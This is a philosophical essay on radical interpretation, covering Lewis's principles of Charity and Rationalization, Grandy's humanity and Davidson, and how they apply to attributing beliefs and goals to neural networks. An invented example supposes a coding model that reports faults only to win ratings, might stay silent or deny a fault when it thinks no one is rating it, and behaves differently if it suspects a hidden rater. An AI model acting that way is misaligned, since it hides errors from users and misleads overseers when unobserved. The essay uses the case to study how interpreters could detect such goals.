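# Charity, Humanity and Rationalization in the Interpretation of Trained Neural Networks

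## Working out what a system believes and wants from physical facts

Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what someone believes, wants and means from facts described without mentioning any of these. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine posed an early version in 1960, when he imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider had learned. Donald Davidson named the problem in 1973, and David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, widened it from a speaker's language to the speaker's whole system of beliefs and desires. Davidson and Lewis both thought that an interpreter has to assume something about the subject in advance, for example that the subject is rational and right about most things.

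They had human beings in mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, extends the problem to artificial neural networks, partly because the safety of an AI system may depend on its goals. Whether assumptions that work for people also work for networks is a separate question, which depends on the assumptions' original purpose.

Philosophers group beliefs and desires together as attitudes. An interpretation assigns attitudes to a subject and, if the subject speaks, meanings to its sentences.

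### Karl

Lewis imagines an interpreter who starts out knowing everything about a man named Karl as a physical system and nothing about his mind. Lewis calls these physical facts P. They include how Karl moves, what light and sound he takes in, the masses and charges of his particles, and his physical history. They also include causal and counterfactual facts, such as how his body would have moved if a different sound had reached his ears. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023), which defends Lewis's theory, adds evolutionary ancestry and possible futures. P must be stated without mental or semantic vocabulary. It can include the paths Karl's fingers follow and the forces they exert, but not the fact that he signs a cheque, because signing requires an intention, and intentions are among the things the interpreter has to work out.

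Given P, the task is to solve for three further things, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates by supposing that Karl speaks German:

- Ao is Karl's attitudes as we would put them in our language. He believes that snow is white.
- Ak is the same attitudes as Karl would put them in his. He believes what "Der Schnee ist weiss" expresses.
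- M is the meanings of Karl's sentences, mainly the conditions under which they are true. "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

Without M, an interpreter could know exactly which German sentences Karl accepts and still have no idea what he thinks. Similarly, a transcript of a chatbot's output is at best evidence about Ak, and inferring Ao from Ak requires a view about what the sentences mean when the chatbot produces them.

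Lewis treats belief and desire as relations to propositions. A proposition is what a sentence says and is true or false, and the English and German sentences about snow express the same one. Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain are different relations to the same proposition. Both belief and desire come in degrees. A degree of belief, or credence, is a subjective probability, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one in four chance of it. A degree of desire, or utility, has no natural zero or unit, so Lewis sets these arbitrarily. A full entry in Ao has the form "Karl believes (or desires), to degree d, at time t, the proposition that so-and-so". Lewis hoped that other attitudes, such as hope and fear, would turn out to be patterns of belief and desire, and was ready to add any that did not.

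None of this requires Karl to have sentences in his head. Elliott explains why with an analogy to temperature. We assign numbers to temperatures because relations among the numbers mirror relations among the temperatures, such as one being hotter than another. Lewis thought that we similarly assign propositions to inner states to keep track of their causes and effects. So an interpreter doesn't need to find anything that looks like a sentence inside a neural network.

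### One action, many explanations

When someone adds sage to a stew, Davidson explains the action by her desire to make the stew taste better and her belief that sage will improve it. But her hand would move the same way if she wanted to ruin the stew and believed that sage would ruin it. The same action can therefore be explained by a different belief, as long as the desire is changed to match.

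Watching her for longer does not obviously help us choose between the two accounts. Suppose the guests grimace and she leaves the sage out next time. On the first account, she has learned that people dislike it. On the second, she mistook the grimaces for delight and concluded that sage doesn't spoil a dinner. The second account attributes a strange belief about faces to her, but it still fits all her movements.

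Behaviour alone does not determine what a system believes and wants, because belief and desire produce action together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a view on which a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Each is defined in terms of the other, so an interpreter can infer the beliefs from behaviour only if they already know the desires, and vice versa.

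There is a similar trade-off between belief and meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and have true beliefs about emeralds, or mean blue and have false ones. Davidson held that no fact about the world decides between these readings, so an interpreter can choose either one as long as they use it consistently.

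P contains far more than behaviour, including facts about the subject's insides, but Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that these inner facts do not break the tie on their own. In his simplified model, a function C gives each possible world (each complete way that things might be) a probability, and a function V scores each world by how much Karl would like it. When Karl receives evidence E, his probabilities update to C(·|E). C and V fit Karl if any evidence he might receive would put him in an inner state that causes behaviour with the highest, or joint-highest, expected V.

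We can group together all the worlds in which Karl gets the same evidence and behaves in the same way. Predictions of what he does depend only on the group's total probability and the probability-weighted average of V within it. We can therefore swap one world's values of C and V with those of another world in the group without changing the predictions.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a group contains two worlds. In both, Karl adds the sage and his guests smile. In world A the guests are happy, and in world B they are miserable but Karl never notices. A sensible interpretation might give A a probability of 0.09 and a score of 10, and B a probability of 0.01 and a score of −10. The group's total probability is then 0.10 and its average score is 8. Giving A's values to B and B's values to A changes neither figure, and Karl would still make the same choices after any evidence.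 But under the new interpretation, Karl thinks his smiling guests are nine times as likely to be miserable as happy, and he wants them to be miserable.

Lewis called his simplifications "dire". His model leaves out changes in basic values and limits on logical ability, among other things. He conjectured, but did not prove, that a more realistic model would allow the same trick. Still, the burden of proof now lies with anyone who thinks that inner causes and outward behaviour are enough to determine what a subject believes and wants. Lewis concluded that interpretation needs further constraints, set in advance, on what sorts of things a subject is apt to believe and want.

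### Determination and discovery

Lewis asks how the physical facts about Karl (P) make it the case that he believes what he does, not how anyone could find out what he believes. He uses an all-knowing interpreter to dramatize the question, but says that the reader can take the device or leave it. The question presupposes what he calls minimal materialism, the thesis that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in their attitudes or meanings. So if P leaves open what Karl believes or means, no hidden mental fact settles it.

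A procedure can correctly describe what determines a system's beliefs and desires even if it is useless for discovering them. Similarly, the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules fixes its temperature, but we measure that temperature with a thermometer, which is no part of what makes the gas hot. One of the three procedures Lewis considers for Karl is to try every possible combination of Ao, Ak and M and keep those that best satisfy the constraints. This would be hopeless as a research plan, but it may be exactly right as a statement of what makes an interpretation correct, and Lewis says outright that he has no interest in a practical method. Conversely, asking Karl what he thinks is usually a good way to find out what he believes, but his beliefs do not consist in his answers.

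Suppose auditors assume that a neural network is rational, and this leads them to misjudge what it will do. Their mistake is a reason to stop using the assumption as a rule of thumb. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that some degree of rationality is part of what it is to have beliefs, because Lewis meant his constraints to apply to P, all the physical facts about the system, and the auditors may have had only a few hundred transcripts. Likewise, accepting that claim about beliefs does not justify applying it to a few hundred transcripts.

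### What P contains for a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output on. The network's activations are the values its units take while it processes a particular input.

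Training sets the weights. In the usual procedure, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, an algorithm measures the network's error on an example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows. In some training, the algorithm uses a reward, a score for what the network did, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score goes to the algorithm, which leaves open whether the network comes to want high scores.

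A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. In posttraining, they train it further on sample conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless output. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this that such a model only predicts tokens. The training objective shaped the model but does not completely describe it, so an interpreter cannot simply copy that objective into Ao as the model's basic desire.

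For a network, P becomes what Chalmers calls the computational facts: its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. He suggests that the weights encode standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief about the capital of France, and that activations encode thoughts that are active at the moment. The network's history takes the place of Karl's upbringing. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the weights of a model like ChatGPT are frozen by the time a user talks to it, so the text of a conversation changes only its activations. Karl has no such clean division between how he takes in evidence while learning and how he takes it in later.

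Surroundings belong in P because, on most theories of content, what a thought is about depends partly on what the thinker has interacted with. Hilary Putnam imagines a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is not H2O. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, not H2O, however similar their brains are to ours. Where facts about a model's surroundings are hard to get, Chalmers would accept descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

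Nobody will ever know all the physical facts about Karl that make up P, but Chalmers argues that near-complete knowledge of a network is within reach. Researchers can read off every weight and activation, run the network on inputs it would never otherwise receive, and change one activation to see what follows. These tests reveal many of the counterfactual facts that Lewis included in P. Some gaps remain, because some questions about what a program will eventually do cannot be answered by any general method, companies keep the details of many models private, and no one can read trillions of words of training text. Even so, nobody studying human beings has come anywhere near such complete knowledge.

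### From concepts to attitudes

Interpretability research explains what AI systems do in terms people can understand, and mechanistic interpretability does this by studying their internal mechanisms. Much of the mechanistic work identifies concepts. One well-known study, which Chalmers discusses, found a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the pattern, the model kept talking about the bridge.

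Chalmers objects that a list of active concepts omits the most important information, namely which propositions a system represents and what attitudes it has towards them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. He therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which tries to identify a system's attitudes, in a sense undemanding enough that even a thermostat has a goal. Ideally, it would produce a thought log, a running record of these attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

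Existing methods partly work for identifying beliefs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to tell which squares held black or white pieces. Altering the activations so that a probe classifies a piece as white instead of black leads the network to make moves that suit a white piece. This looks a good deal like a belief about the board. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the technique to goals, because training a probe requires examples with known answers, and nobody has independent answers for goals. The stew example raised the same difficulty, which remains when we read activations instead of watching behaviour.

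Even readings of belief can be fragile. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to detect whether a model takes statements to be true, and Millière and Buckner report that these probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, conclude that methods of this kind are too fragile to answer questions about belief and desire unless severe behavioural tests across many settings back them up. So someone could have most of P and still be unable to read it. Chalmers grants that there is no complete theory leading from computational facts to attitudes, and expects the research to take decades.

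*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises the worry that if several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint equally well, there is no single sequence of thoughts to log, and the log will reflect choices that the interpreter made beforehand. Better instruments would not solve this problem. The abstract suggests either giving up the idea that attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns or finding constraints so strict that only one interpretation satisfies them.

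Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the constraints and several compromises do about equally well, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved that the known constraints allow this, he wrote, they would have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints.

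## Lewis's principles: Charity, Rationalization and truthful speech

In 1974 Lewis proposed six principles that an interpretation of Karl must satisfy, at least roughly. He drew them from what he called our general theory of persons, the everyday understanding of how people's beliefs and desires relate to what they see, do and say. Philosophers usually call this folk psychology. Lewis thought it resembles a scientific theory that introduces new terms. Part of it is a definition, under which a system of states counts as someone's beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to the principles. The rest is the empirical claim that almost every human being has such a system. Lewis wanted the theory to contain only common sense because everyone uses the concepts of belief and desire. He thought that adding specialist scientific findings would change the subject.

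In the table, P again stands for the physical facts, Ao for Karl's attitudes expressed in our language, Ak for the same attitudes expressed in his, and M for what his sentences mean.

| Principle | What it constrains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Ao, given P | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his history |
| Rationalization | Ao, given P | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
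| Truthfulness | Ao and M together | Karl and the people he talks to have a convention of speaking truly, if his sentences mean what M assigns to them |
| Generativity | M | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the truth conditions of all Karl's sentences |
| Manifestation | Ak, given P (and slightly Ao) | What Karl is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | Ao, M and Ak together | Karl's attitudes are the same in his language and in ours |

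Generativity rules out an M that is an endless list of sentences paired with meanings. The Triangle Principle requires consistency. If "Der Schnee ist weiss" means that snow is white, then Karl's degree of belief in the German sentence, as given in Ak, must equal his degree of belief that snow is white, as given in Ao. Lewis thought that some of the six principles might be redundant and that he might have missed others.

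### Charity

Charity requires an interpreter to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, judged by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis expected the objection that these standards are only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

The simplest version, crude charity, ascribes our own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other principles allow it. Lewis thought this was uncharitable to people whose circumstances have misled them. Suppose the clock in Karl's town runs ten minutes fast and he has never had reason to doubt it. Crude charity favours ascribing our own, correct belief about the time to him. Lewis would ascribe the mistaken belief, because we would have made the same mistake in Karl's place. He would also avoid ascribing to Karl any belief of ours that Karl has had no reason to share.

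His improved version has two parts. There must be a single inductive method (a way of getting from evidence to beliefs) that would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. There must also be a single set of basic values (things wanted for their own sake) that would produce roughly our desires from our beliefs and roughly Karl's desires from his:

- method(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and method(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs
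- values(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and values(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

So Karl's desires can differ greatly from ours and still satisfy Charity. Suppose he has a cough, and a misprinted label has convinced him that a bottle of vinegar is cough medicine. He wants to drink from the bottle and we don't, but we all want to be well, and his false belief explains the difference. Charity would count against an interpretation on which he knows that the bottle contains vinegar, knows that drinking it will make him ill, and wants to be ill for its own sake.

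Elliott points out that Charity also limits what Karl believed before he had any evidence. Two people who update on the same evidence in the same way can still disagree afterward because they started with different beliefs. Someone who begins almost certain that the future will be unlike the past will learn very little from experience. The "roughly" in both parts allows for upbringing to change a person's inductive method and basic values.

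### Rationalization

Charity connects Karl's attitudes to his past, and Rationalization connects them to his behaviour. If his arm goes up, Ao should contain beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea at that moment. Lewis made this precise with decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice. We list the things Karl might do at a given time, so that exactly one of them happens. The expected utility of an act *a* is

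EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is Karl's credence in that outcome if he does *a*, and U(*o*) is how much he wants it. An interpretation satisfies Rationalization if no alternative has a higher expected utility than the act Karl actually performs. Ties are allowed.

Lewis held that decision theory, in its basic form, only systematizes platitudes about belief, desire and choice that everyone already accepts. He therefore did not count it as the kind of specialist science he wanted to keep out.

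As an invented example, suppose a language model has been writing code for a user. It finds a fault in its own earlier work and reports it. Here are two interpretations:

- Reading A: the model wants to help the user. It has a credence of 0.9 that reporting will do so and 0.1 that staying silent will.
- Reading B: the model wants a good rating. It has a credence of 0.9 that reporting will earn one and 0.1 that staying silent will.

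Success has a utility of 10 and failure has a utility of 0. On both Reading A and Reading B, reporting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and silence has 0.1 × 10 = 1. Reporting is therefore rational on either reading, and a thousand more reports under the same conditions would not favour one reading over the other.

Suppose the model learns that nobody will rate the conversation. On Reading A, reporting still scores 9 and keeping quiet scores 1. On Reading B, the model can no longer get what it wants, so both options score 0. Rationalization allows either option in a tie, so a model that wanted only ratings might still report. But if the extra work of reporting lowers utility by 1, a model that wants to help should still report (8 against 1), while a model that wants a rating should keep quiet (−1 against 0). An interpreter therefore has to find evidence that makes one goal unattainable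 and also make sure that the system has some reason to change its behavior.

Strictly, P records only that the model produced a string of text. Calling this a report is already an interpretation, as is saying that Karl signs a cheque. Lewis was willing to restate the principle for behaviour described in terms of intentions.

Rationalization is also weak without the other principles, because Lewis asked for a "suitable" list of alternatives, and what is suitable may depend on what Karl thinks he can do. Elliott discusses the philosopher Robert Williams's example of the option-fatalist, who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does. Her act is trivially the best of her options, so Rationalization can never rule out this interpretation of anyone. An interpreter could explain every output of every neural network in the same way. Elliott answers that nobody with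 reasonable starting beliefs and an ordinary history of evidence would end up believing this. This answer excludes the option-fatalist by limiting what she can believe, without relying on her behaviour.

### Believing truths and telling them

Suppose instead that the model writes "There is no fault" when there is one. It may be mistaken, or it may know about the fault and be lying. Or the sentence may mean something different when the model writes it than when we do.

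Charity gives an interpreter reason to think that the model's beliefs are true, unless its evidence was misleading. Whether the model is lying is a different question, because a liar can have true beliefs and a sincere speaker can be wrong about everything. Lewis used separate principles for speech.

Truthfulness concerns the link between attitudes and meanings. Lewis imagines that Karl's language contains the word "Ionlay!" and that M makes it true when a lion is present. For M to be right about this, Karl must want not to say "Ionlay!" unless there is a lion, and he must believe there is a lion when he hears someone else say it. He must also believe that the people he talks to have the same desire and respond in the same way, and that they expect all this of him, or at least don't expect otherwise, and so on. Lewis called this pattern of attitudes a convention of truthfulness. It helps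 determine what "Ionlay!" means, but Karl may still say it when there is no lion, because a stronger desire can override his desire to speak truly.

Manifestation is closer to the everyday assumption that people say what they believe. The sentences that Karl could be brought to utter should normally express things he believes to a high degree. Lewis made an exception for cases where Ao gives Karl a special reason for deception or secrecy. Because of this exception, anyone who hopes to learn about a system by asking it first needs to know enough about its desires to rule out a motive for misleading them. If the model in the example wants a good rating and expects to lose it by admitting a mistake, its denial is poor evidence of what it believes about the code.

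Lewis stated Manifestation only for beliefs. He thought there should be a companion principle for desires but didn't see how to formulate it. So even for human beings, his principles give less support to taking people at their word about what they want than about what they believe.

### Attitudes before language

The order in which an interpreter applies the principles affects how much weight speech carries. Lewis compared an order modelled on Davidson's work with one he preferred.

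In the Davidsonian order, the interpreter uses Charity to make a first guess at Karl's attitudes. They use this guess to set aside occasions when Karl might be lying, then infer his beliefs, as expressed in his own language, from what he is disposed to say. Next they work out what his sentences mean by balancing Charity, which favours meanings that make his beliefs sensible, against Generativity, which favours simple rules. They work out his desires last, from his behaviour as a whole. If the result changes their view of when he might be lying, they repeat the steps until the result stops changing.

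Lewis objected that this method makes no use of Truthfulness, and so neglects language as a social practice. He also objected that it uses Rationalization only to work out desires, although what people do when they aren't speaking is also evidence of what they believe. He suspected that the central step, solving for belief and meaning together from the sentences Karl accepts, might leave a great deal undetermined even if the full set of principles would not.

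Lewis prefers to start with attitudes. The interpreter uses Charity and Rationalization to fill in Ao completely from Karl's history and behaviour, treating his utterances as movements to be explained, like those of his arm. The interpreter then uses Truthfulness and Generativity to determine what Karl's sentences mean, and the Triangle Principle to derive Ak. Manifestation adds no further constraint, because if Karl wants to speak truly, acts on his desires and means what M assigns to his sentences, he will normally say what he believes.

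This order is hard to follow with a language model, because nearly all of its behaviour is text. The interpreter first has to treat the sentence "I found a fault" as an event and ask what beliefs and desires would make it worth producing. They can treat it as testimony only after answering that question, and they have little other behaviour to use as evidence.

Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, doubts that Lewis himself managed to put attitudes first. In reply to an argument of Putnam's, Lewis developed an account of how to interpret a language. Roughly, it assigns things and reasonably natural properties to a speaker's words so that as much as possible of what the speaker accepts comes out true. Lewis said he would rather have started with attitudes and had taken up language only because Putnam did. Stalnaker doesn't see how to turn this into an account of thought without assuming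 that people think in inner sentences, which Lewis wanted to leave open. Lewis's definition of fit partly answers the objection, because it assigns probabilities and values to whole inner states and doesn't mention sentences.

### Fit comes first

Lewis came to think that the 1974 paper had conceded too much to Davidson. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also called its statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", because what a state of Karl's counts as may depend on what that state does in others like him. In his later theory he divided the constraints differently, putting principles of fit first and presumptions about content second.

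Fit requires the content of an inner state to match the state's typical causes and effects. In Lewis's example, a state typically caused by round things before the eyes is a good candidate for being the visual experience of something round, provided that it also tends to produce the belief that something round is there. Similarly, a state is an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically makes the hand go up. If a system of beliefs and desires makes raising the hand a good idea, it should typically cause that intention.

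In the simplified model that Lewis used for his world-swapping argument, an interpretation has to match what Karl would do after *any* evidence he might receive. Elliott emphasizes "any" because it adds something to Charity and Rationalization. As Lewis stated them in 1974, Charity concerns only the evidence Karl has actually had, and Rationalization concerns only what he actually does. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi describes the two principles as voters who rank the possible interpretations, with the best compromise winning. She adds a third voter, who ranks interpretations by how natural the ascribed contents are. Elliott objects that no compromise between these voters can take account of what Karl would have done if he had learned something else, because none of their rankings depends on it.

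He illustrates the point with a fear of clowns. Karl may be disposed to run away at the sight of a red nose and silly shoes, and this disposition is part of his fear of clowns even if he never sees one.

The same goes for the fault report. Suppose every user tells the model that they will rate it. Then its actual evidence and behaviour leave Readings A and B tied. Fit can still separate them, because an interpretation gives the model's state before the user's message arrives one set of probabilities and one set of values. These have to account for both what the model does after reading "I will rate this" and what it would have done after reading "nobody will rate this". Researchers can often test directly what a network would have done.

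However, they have to pay attention to what the system learns from the test. Some economists and philosophers hold that we can discover someone's preferences by restricting their options and seeing what they choose. Elliott shows how this can go wrong with an example in which Karl is cycling towards another cyclist on a narrow path. Karl would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. We take away his first choice and expect him to carry on. But Karl has to find out that he can't change lanes, and he may then conclude that the other cyclist can't either. So he stops. He has chosen the option he had ranked last, although his basic desires haven't changed. Someone who removes a model's favourite option and then records its next choice may make the same mistake.

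### Presumptions about content

As the world-swapping argument showed, fit alone leaves some interpretations tied. Consider a third reading of the fault report.

On Reading C, as on Reading B, the model wants a good rating. But it is also certain that a hidden rater rates every conversation and gives a good rating exactly when the model has helped the user. Its other beliefs are the same as on Reading A. When the user writes that nobody will rate the conversation, the model concludes that the user doesn't know about the hidden rater. Updating on evidence can never lower a credence of 1, and no message the model could receive would be strictly incompatible with a hidden rater. So after any evidence, the model's credence that an act will earn a good rating equals its credence that the act will help. The expected utilities on Readings A and C are therefore always equal, so no test of behaviour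 can distinguish the two readings.

A mere suspicion can have much the same effect. Let *q* be the model's credence, after the user's message, that a hidden rater exists. Reporting is then worth 9*q* minus its cost, and silence is worth *q*, so the model should report whenever 8*q* exceeds the cost. With a cost of 1, any credence above 1/8 is enough. Unless *q* is 1, a tester could tell this model from a helpful one by raising the cost to between 8*q* and 8, where only the helpful model would still report.

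Lewis excluded interpretations like Reading C with presumptions about what a subject is apt to believe and want. He called them principles of "humanity" and cited Richard Grandy, whose own principle is that interpreters should expect the errors a person would make. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis described three presumptions of this kind.

One constraint on interpretation concerns basic desires. Lewis grants that there is no disputing about tastes, but says that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". Wanting the mud for a skin treatment or to win a bet makes sense. Lewis means a person who wants it for its own sake and can say nothing further about why. An interpreter who arrives at such a bedrock desire should presume that they have misread the person. The standard of intelligibility is human. Elliott thinks that Lewis would doubtless have allowed Martians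 to have different basic desires, although Lewis's remarks on the subject are brief.

Another presumption, the one that excludes Reading C, concerns what seems plausible before any evidence comes in. Wanting a good rating is intelligible, but it is unreasonable to be certain from the outset that there is a rater nobody can detect. The exclusion is less secure for a trained system than for Karl. If developers trained the model on many rated conversations, it would have some reason to suspect that someone is rating it now. That history could justify a fairly high *q*, but not certainty.

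The remaining presumption favours natural contents over gerrymandered ones. Lewis illustrates it with Saul Kripke's example of quaddition, which gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above a certain bound. Someone doing sums intends to add, not to quadd. But if all their numbers have been small, nothing they have done shows this. Even what they would do with a large number may not show it, since they might put the homework away and complain that it is too hard. Lewis answers that we should interpret them as adding by default, because cases of adding resemble one another in a way that cases of quadding do not. Someone could intend to quadd, for instance to tease philosophers, but something about them has to count in favour of that interpretation.

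All three presumptions are defeasible, and Elliott reads them mainly as ways of choosing between interpretations that fit equally well. In the fault report case, if the model stops reporting faults as soon as it believes that no rating will follow, Reading B fits and Reading A does not. We then can't choose Reading A because we would find a wish to help more admirable.

Lewis also thought that the problem of interpretation has no solution without the presumption in favour of natural contents. He therefore warned against treating the presumption as a generalization about how minds happen to work, since there is no independent way to find out what people believe and then check whether it holds. If he is right, nobody could discover by experiment that a system usually has gerrymandered beliefs. At most, they could find that the most natural interpretation fits the system badly.

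### How rational is rational enough?

The formula for Rationalization suggests that Lewis expected Karl always to do the best thing by his own lights. Many philosophers have attributed to Lewis the stronger claim that the correct interpretation is the one that makes Karl as rational as possible given his evidence and behaviour. Elliott finds versions of this reading in work by Lara Buchak, Naomi Thompson, Robert Williams, Thomas Brouwer and colleagues, Anandi Hattiangadi, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, and Ray Buchanan and Sinan Dogramaci. He calls it a myth and names Declan Smithies and colleagues as rare exceptions who recognized it as one. This reading matters beyond the history of philosophy because Hattiangadi, Eriksson and Hájek, and Buchanan and Dogramaci all rely on it in their objections to Lewis.

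Elliott distinguishes ideal rationality, a standard we would like to meet but usually don't, from near-enough rationality, which means being more rational than not, with room for error. He argues that Lewis required only the latter. His most direct evidence is *Reduction of Mind*, where Lewis denies that anyone with beliefs and desires must be an ideally rational agent. Lewis says that human rationality is very imperfect and that ordinary people know this. Folk psychology can therefore be a theory of imperfect rationality and still define what beliefs and desires are. In a 1968 letter, Lewis noted that ideal rationality would take enormous memory and calculation, so people take shortcuts.

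Elliott also argues from the structure of Lewis's theory, on which beliefs and desires are whatever states come closest to playing the roles that folk psychology describes. If folk psychology describes people who make mistakes, the interpretation that matches it best will ascribe some mistakes. The most flattering interpretation would be the best match only if folk psychology described people as perfectly rational, and Lewis thought it plainly does not.

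Lewis sometimes said that a person's attitudes are roughly those that would best rationalize their behaviour. Some of the confusion comes from reading "best rationalize" as "make as rational as possible". That reading would make over-rationalizing impossible, but Elliott points to passages in which Lewis treats it as a mistake to avoid.

Suppose the model reports 95 faults out of 100, and the five it leaves out are all deep inside very long files. An interpreter who wants to make the model as rational as possible will look for attitudes that make all hundred choices correct, such as a desire to help only users whose files are short. An interpreter who expects only approximate rationality can say that the model wants to help everyone and sometimes overlooks faults. The second reading is more natural, but it still has to fit the model's behavior in other cases. If someone points out a fault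 in a long file to the model and it then tells the user, it had probably overlooked the others. If it still doesn't tell the user, the stranger desire becomes a serious candidate.

Elliott's case is convincing on the whole, though he concedes that Lewis is partly to blame. The 1974 paper is one of only two places where Lewis used a decision-theoretic model to describe attitudes without adding that it idealizes too much. Even there he hedged, asking for attitudes "coherent enough" to allow comparisons of expected utility and for conformity to the principles "for the most part, more or less".

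On Lewis's account, a name such as "belief" refers to whatever state comes closest to playing the right role, as long as it comes close enough. If nothing does, the name refers to nothing. Lewis never said how close is close enough, and he doubted that there is an exact answer. He compared this with "dephlogisticated air", a term eighteenth-century chemists used in a theory that turned out to be false. He thought that no fact settles whether the term refers to oxygen or to nothing. He had no such doubts about human beliefs. He also thought that there might soon be artificial intelligences whose states play these roles, or come close enough, while being physically very different from ours.

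## Grandy's principle of humanity: expecting the errors a person would make

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in 1973 to correct the principle of charity, and Lewis took the word "humanity" from him. Grandy understood charity as advice to find as much truth as possible in what people say. He objected that an interpreter who follows this advice can credit someone with a true belief they had no way of acquiring, when they have made a mistake.

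### From one name to a whole language

Neil Wilson coined the phrase "principle of charity" in 1959 to explain how a name comes to refer to someone. In his example, Charles says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died by violence on the Ides of March, was addicted to a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and was Boudica's husband. We understand every word except the name. Wilson takes the name to refer to whichever individual makes the most of these statements true. Julius Caesar fits the first four and another man fits only the last, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

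Siantonas (2023) points out that under Wilson's rule, it does not matter how Charles came by his statements. He might have memorized a half-false list at school and then, by luck, forgotten most of the falsehoods. The rule counts his true statements whether or not he had any reason to believe them. Jackman (2003) stresses in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* that Wilson thought making the most statements true is part of what it is to be the person a name refers to, not just a clue to what Charles means.

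In 1960, Quine extended charity from names to whole languages, but in a weaker form. His translator takes a word to mean "not" if adding it to a short sentence makes speakers reject what they accepted and accept what they rejected. If a translation has a whole people accepting a plain contradiction, the translator should suspect the translation, because "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Quine thought we do the same with speakers of our own language. In a passage that *A New Approach to Charity* quotes, he says we sometimes give a neighbour's "cool" or "square" an unusual sense because it makes the remark less absurd.

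He later shortened the advice to "save the obvious". If people standing in the rain won't accept a sentence, it probably doesn't mean "It is raining". This keeps interpreters from attributing glaring errors to speakers, but Jackman notes that it gives little help with words that occur mainly in beliefs that aren't obvious.

Davidson applied charity to everything a speaker holds true. Suppose Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it isn't. Davidson treats this as evidence that the sentence is true in Kurt's language if and only if it is raining. The inference works only if Kurt is usually right about the rain, so Davidson's interpreter chooses meanings that make speakers right as often as possible in the interpreter's view. Davidson also held that we have no reason to think a creature has beliefs at all unless we can find beliefs in it that are "largely consistent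 and true by our own standards".

Jackman complains that Davidson conflated consistency with truth. A careful detective working from planted evidence can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the crime. Davidson later named a separate principle for each, and Lander University's entry on charity summarizes them. Under the Principle of Coherence, an interpreter looks for logical consistency in a speaker's thought. Under the Principle of Correspondence, the interpreter takes the speaker to be responding to the features of the world that we would respond to in similar circumstances.

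### The man with the martini

Grandy argued in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973) that we translate what people say mainly to predict what they will do. From the translation we infer their beliefs and desires, and from those we work out how they will act. The last step needs some model of how attitudes lead to action. Grandy thought we use ourselves as the model, by imagining that we have the other person's beliefs and desires and considering what we would do. He did not think we use decision theory in practice, apparently because it would need a complete set of the person's attitudes, which we never have.

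This works only if the other person's attitudes are related to one another roughly as ours are. Grandy therefore proposed the principle of humanity, under which we should ascribe to someone a "pattern of relations among beliefs, desires, and the world" as similar to our own as possible.

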